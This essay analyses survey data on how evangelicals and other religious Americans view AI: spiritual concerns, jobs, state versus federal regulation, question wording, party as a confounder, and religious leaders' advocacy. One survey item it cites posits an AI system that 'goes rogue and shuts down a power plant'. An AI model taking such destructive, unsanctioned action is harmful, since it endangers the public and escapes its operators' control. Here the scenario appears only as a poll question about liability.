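From 2 to 7 September 2025, Lifeway Research, an evangelical organisation, surveyed 1,200 Protestants who attend church at least monthly. Its report, *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counts respondents as having evangelical beliefs if they strongly agreed with four statements about the authority of the Bible, the importance of evangelism, Jesus's death for sin, and salvation through him alone. In this group, 67% agreed that they were "concerned about AI's influence on Christianity", compared with 55% of other churchgoers.

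This 12-point gap is the clearest difference between evangelicals and others in these surveys, but it may have little to do with AI. People with strong Christian beliefs have more reason to worry about anything that might influence Christianity, whether a chatbot or a television series. Presbyterian and Reformed churchgoers (64%) and Baptists (62%) were also more concerned than Methodists (48%).

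Surveys about AI in spiritual life can seem to contradict one another. In a November 2025 survey of 1,514 adults by Barna Group, a Christian research firm, 48% of practising Christians trusted AI to help them grow spiritually, Christianity Daily reports. But in a 2025 Pew survey, 73% of adults wanted to keep AI out of religious advice entirely, according to Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025).

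The two surveys covered different people, and their wording also matters. Someone who uses an app to find a psalm could say that AI helps him grow and still object to AI giving advice about God. Barna did the research with Gloo, which sells AI tools to churches and so has an interest in showing that Christians trust them. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* reports in its headline a finding from the same research that runs against that interest.

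National polls include too few members of smaller faiths to reveal much about their views. A representative sample of 1,000 adults would contain about 17 Jews, 12 Muslims and 11 Buddhists. Rasmussen Reports still lists Jews and Muslims separately, as it does evangelicals, in its tables on concern about AI.

### Catastrophe, jobs and regulation

No pollster seems to have published evangelicals' answers to a question about losing control of AI or about human extinction. The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence covered the general public.

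*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a related survey of almost 6,200 Americans, conducted for the Institute for Family Studies with extra respondents in six states. When asked about an AI system that goes rogue and shuts down a power plant, 69% of voters wanted the company to be liable. This doesn't measure fear, because people can want a penalty for something they think will never happen.

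On jobs, pollsters get similar answers from the public as a whole:

- CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May 2026 whether AI would increase, decrease or not affect the number of jobs in the United States. "Decrease" was the choice of 65%, and 18% chose "increase".
- Marist Poll (2025) gave 1,542 adults two statements to choose between in July 2025, and 67% said AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates.
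- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March 2026 that seven in ten people thought AI would cut jobs.

People are less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. Toscano and Stone asked voters how worried they were that AI would take their job in the next two years, and 27% were fairly or very worried, while 47% were not worried at all. A large majority can therefore be pessimistic in a poll about jobs in general, even though most of them expect to keep working.

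None of these figures shows what evangelicals expect. Marist's tables break down responses by region, race, income and type of community, but not by religion. In the South, where evangelicals are most numerous, 66% expected a net loss of jobs, almost exactly the national figure. This is only weak evidence of evangelicals' views, because the South also has tens of millions of people who aren't evangelical.

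Support for regulation is broad. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters for Fox News (2026), 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens that spring whether AI should be more or less regulated, 48% said "much more" and 27% said "somewhat more". Toscano and Stone found that 62% of voters wanted states to be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home.

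Republicans' answers are an unreliable substitute for those of evangelicals. White evangelicals cast only about a third of Republican votes, so they could differ a good deal from other Republicans without the party's average showing it.

### How advocacy groups word their questions

The Institute for Family Studies opposes federal preemption of state AI regulations, and its polls are the main evidence that voters do too. In June 2025 it asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 about the moratorium on state AI laws, and 55% opposed it while 18% supported it, according to a summary in Journal of Cyber Policy, *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*. The institute's *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reported an almost identical result that November, with 57% opposed and 19% in favor.

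The November question accurately described the plan as "Congress adding a provision to a military spending bill" that would block state AI laws, but it combined two issues. A voter who wanted a single national standard might still dislike putting it in a defence bill, and could give only one answer. About a quarter of voters took neither side in either poll, and many others had probably never thought about preemption before. A supporter of preemption would probably get a much more favourable answer by asking whether companies should follow one national rule or fifty different ones.

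Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for AI safeguards, surveyed about 750 Republican voters on 8–10 May. It asked how concerned they were that "foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals, or hostile governments" could exploit advanced AI to cause serious harm to Americans, and 83% were very or somewhat concerned. Few Republicans would say they were unconcerned about a threat described that way. In the next question, the group told voters that President Trump was considering a plan to test advanced AI for national security risks before release, and 77% supported the plan.

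That second result mixes support for testing with support for Trump. It suggests that Republicans would support safety testing if he did, but it doesn't show that they would demand it against his wishes. He has since dismissed the need for guardrails.

The fairest way to test the effect of wording is to split a sample at random and give each half a different version of the question. Marquette did this with a question about data centres, naming Google and Meta in one version and referring only to "companies" in the other. Of the people who saw the names, 72% said the costs outweighed the benefits, compared with 67% of those who did not, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

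The results by religion varied much more. When the question named the companies, opposition was 26 points higher among Catholics and 14 points lower among mainline Protestants. There is no obvious reason why naming them would move the two groups in opposite directions, and each figure rests on fewer than a hundred people, so chance probably explains much of the variation. Results from only one version of the question could therefore be misleading about either group.

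### A gap that shrinks and a gap that grows

A difference between evangelicals and other people may come from something besides religion. For example, evangelicals are more Republican than average, so a gap between them and the non-religious may be due to party. Researchers account for this by comparing people who are alike in other respects, such as party.

Marquette's data centre figures show the effect of party. Born-again Protestants were about 10 points less likely than people with no religion to say that the costs of data centres outweigh the benefits. Among Republicans, 62% said so, compared with 76% of Democrats and 73% of independents. Asked about the next election for Congress, born-again Protestants chose the Republican by 63% to 25%, while people with no religion chose the Democrat by 60% to 24%.

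If religion had no effect and only party mattered, born-again Protestants' opposition would be roughly:

(0.63 × 62) + (0.25 × 76) + (0.12 × 73) ≈ 67%

The 0.12 is everyone who chose neither party, treated here as independents. The same sum for people with no religion gives about 72%.

| Question | Group | Actual | Expected from party alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costs of data centres outweigh benefits | Born-again Protestants | 67% | 67% |
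| | No religion | 78% | 72% |
| AI is bad for society | Born-again Protestants | 74% | 68% |
| | No religion | 71% | 72% |

Party therefore accounts for about half of the gap on data centres. But adjusting for party widens the gap on whether AI is bad for society, from three points to about six. Republicans in this survey are less negative about AI than Democrats, so party alone would make born-again Protestants less negative than the non-religious, yet they are slightly more negative. The calculation is rough, and a six-point gap could still be due to chance, but the result suggests that party loyalty isn't the reason evangelicals dislike AI.

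A hypothetical example shows how a gap between evangelicals and others can disappear completely. Suppose a county has only two groups of people. Among retired Republicans without degrees who never use AI, 80% think it is bad for society. Among young Democrats with degrees who use it every day, 60% think so. Within each group, evangelicals and others give the same answers. If 70% of evangelicals but only 30% of others belong to the first group, then 74% of evangelicals and 66% of others will call AI bad. This eight-point gap would disappear once a pollster held party, age, education and AI use constant, because religion has no effect in this example.

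Marquette found that 60% of recent AI users called AI bad, compared with 85% of non-users, a far larger gap than any between religious groups. But born-again Protestants use ChatGPT about as much as people with no religion do, so AI use can't explain much of the difference between these two groups' views. College graduates and people over 60 were less negative about AI than average.

To hold all four constant at once, a researcher would need each person's answers, not just the published tables. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,320 adults, breaks down attitudes to AI by party, AI use and age, but not by religion.

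Researchers can also control for too many variables. If a pastor persuades his congregation to avoid chatbots, and they grow more suspicious of AI as a result, their low use of AI is part of how he influenced their views. Comparing them only with other people who don't use AI would hide his influence.

### Academic studies and other countries

Academics have studied how believers react to machines more than which AI laws they want. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (2023), Karataş and Cutright report eight experiments with 2,462 people. Participants prompted to think about God became more willing to consider an AI's recommendations, on subjects from food to mutual funds. The researchers think this happens because thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that human advisers make mistakes. Data on automated financial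 advice from more than 53,000 people in 21 countries showed a similar pattern.

This result is almost the opposite of what religious warnings about idolatry would suggest. But psychologists have often struggled to reproduce experiments that rely on brief prompts. Someone who takes investment advice from software may also still want the government to regulate such software.

In *Exposure to robot preachers undermines religious commitment* (2023), Jackson and colleagues studied a Buddhist temple in Japan that had introduced a robot preacher, and ran a randomised experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore. Worshippers found robots less credible than human preachers and donated less after hearing robots preach.

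Some of the same researchers have argued that automation can weaken religion. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), they used data on more than three million people and found that religion had declined more where people were more exposed to robots and AI. The pattern held across countries, American metropolitan areas and individuals, even after they allowed for wealth and for other technologies such as electricity. If they are right, when a survey finds that less religious people are more comfortable with AI, the reason may be that working with the technology made some of them less religious.

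None of these studies measures support for AI regulation. Almost no evidence exists on whether religious people outside the United States support it, although church leaders in Africa, Europe and Asia have issued statements about it.

### Whether a religious message changes minds

Toscano and Stone asked voters whether they agreed with statements by five public figures, without saying who had made them. Pope Leo XIV's appeal to AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment" won the most agreement, at 60%, followed by Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man, at 44%. Sam Altman's hopes for faster scientific progress got 38%, David Sacks's call to cut red tape got 35%, and Marc Andreessen's description of AI as a moral obligation got 32%.

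The comparison favours Leo, though, because he asks only that developers be good, which hardly anyone opposes, while Sacks asks for a policy with obvious critics. The test also doesn't measure the effect of Leo's authority, since nobody knew that the words were a pope's. The researchers could have measured that by attributing the same sentence to Leo for some voters, to a scientist for others and to nobody for the rest, and then asking everyone about a particular law.

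The researchers ran an experiment in which each voter considered a candidate from a randomly chosen party with a randomly chosen position on AI. Voters of both parties preferred candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state regulation, but those in the six selected states were more hostile, especially in Michigan and Louisiana. The experiment included no religious message, and the researchers acknowledge that what people say about switching their votes deserves some scepticism.

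An earlier encyclical is probably the best guide to what a religious messenger can achieve. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) compared American surveys from before and after Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, which called for action on climate change. People who had heard of the encyclical were no more worried about the climate overall, but they were more divided along political lines. Conservative Catholics, whose political allies disagreed with the pope, tended to see him as less credible on the subject.

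The response to AI may differ from the response to climate change because the parties are less divided over AI than they were over climate. Marquette finished its interviews a month before Pope Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*, so repeating its question now would give researchers a similar before-and-after comparison.

### Whether leaders speak for their members

The pastors who wrote to Trump in 2025 praised AI as a historic breakthrough and did not want it to slow down. They seem more enthusiastic than the born-again Protestants in Marquette's survey, three-quarters of whom call AI's development bad for society. The letter's warnings are probably closer to what churchgoers think. But many churchgoers also use ChatGPT, so calling AI bad doesn't mean they want it stopped. Leaders who have signed calls to prohibit superintelligence can't cite any survey of evangelicals in support.

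The faith leaders who defended state AI laws have a stronger claim to public support, since most voters seem to agree with them, even allowing for the wording of the polls. The candidate experiment suggests that Republican voters would at least not punish a politician who took the leaders' side, though it is less clear whether many would reward one.

Religious leaders may be furthest behind on the issue of work. They have made far more detailed requests about deepfakes and chatbots than about jobs. Yet when Toscano and Stone asked parents what worried them about their children's future, 38% chose AI's effect on job prospects and 26% chose passing on religious practice. These were parents in general, and devout parents might well reverse the order.

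Data on smaller faiths are lacking, but Toscano and Stone surveyed Utah separately, which provides some evidence about Latter-day Saints. Utahns were slightly more likely than voters elsewhere to favour candidates who would restrain AI companies. That fits the church's support for a law on deepfakes, though many Utahns are not Latter-day Saints.

Churchgoers are also divided about whether they want guidance on AI. Lifeway found that 42% would value a sermon on how biblical principles apply to AI and 43% would not. Half of those under 30 were interested, compared with a third of those aged 65 and over. Lifeway also interviewed 1,003 pastors that month for *Pastors’ Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but asked them about using AI in ministry. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of pastors whether they agree with the letters that a few dozen of their colleagues have sent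 to Washington.
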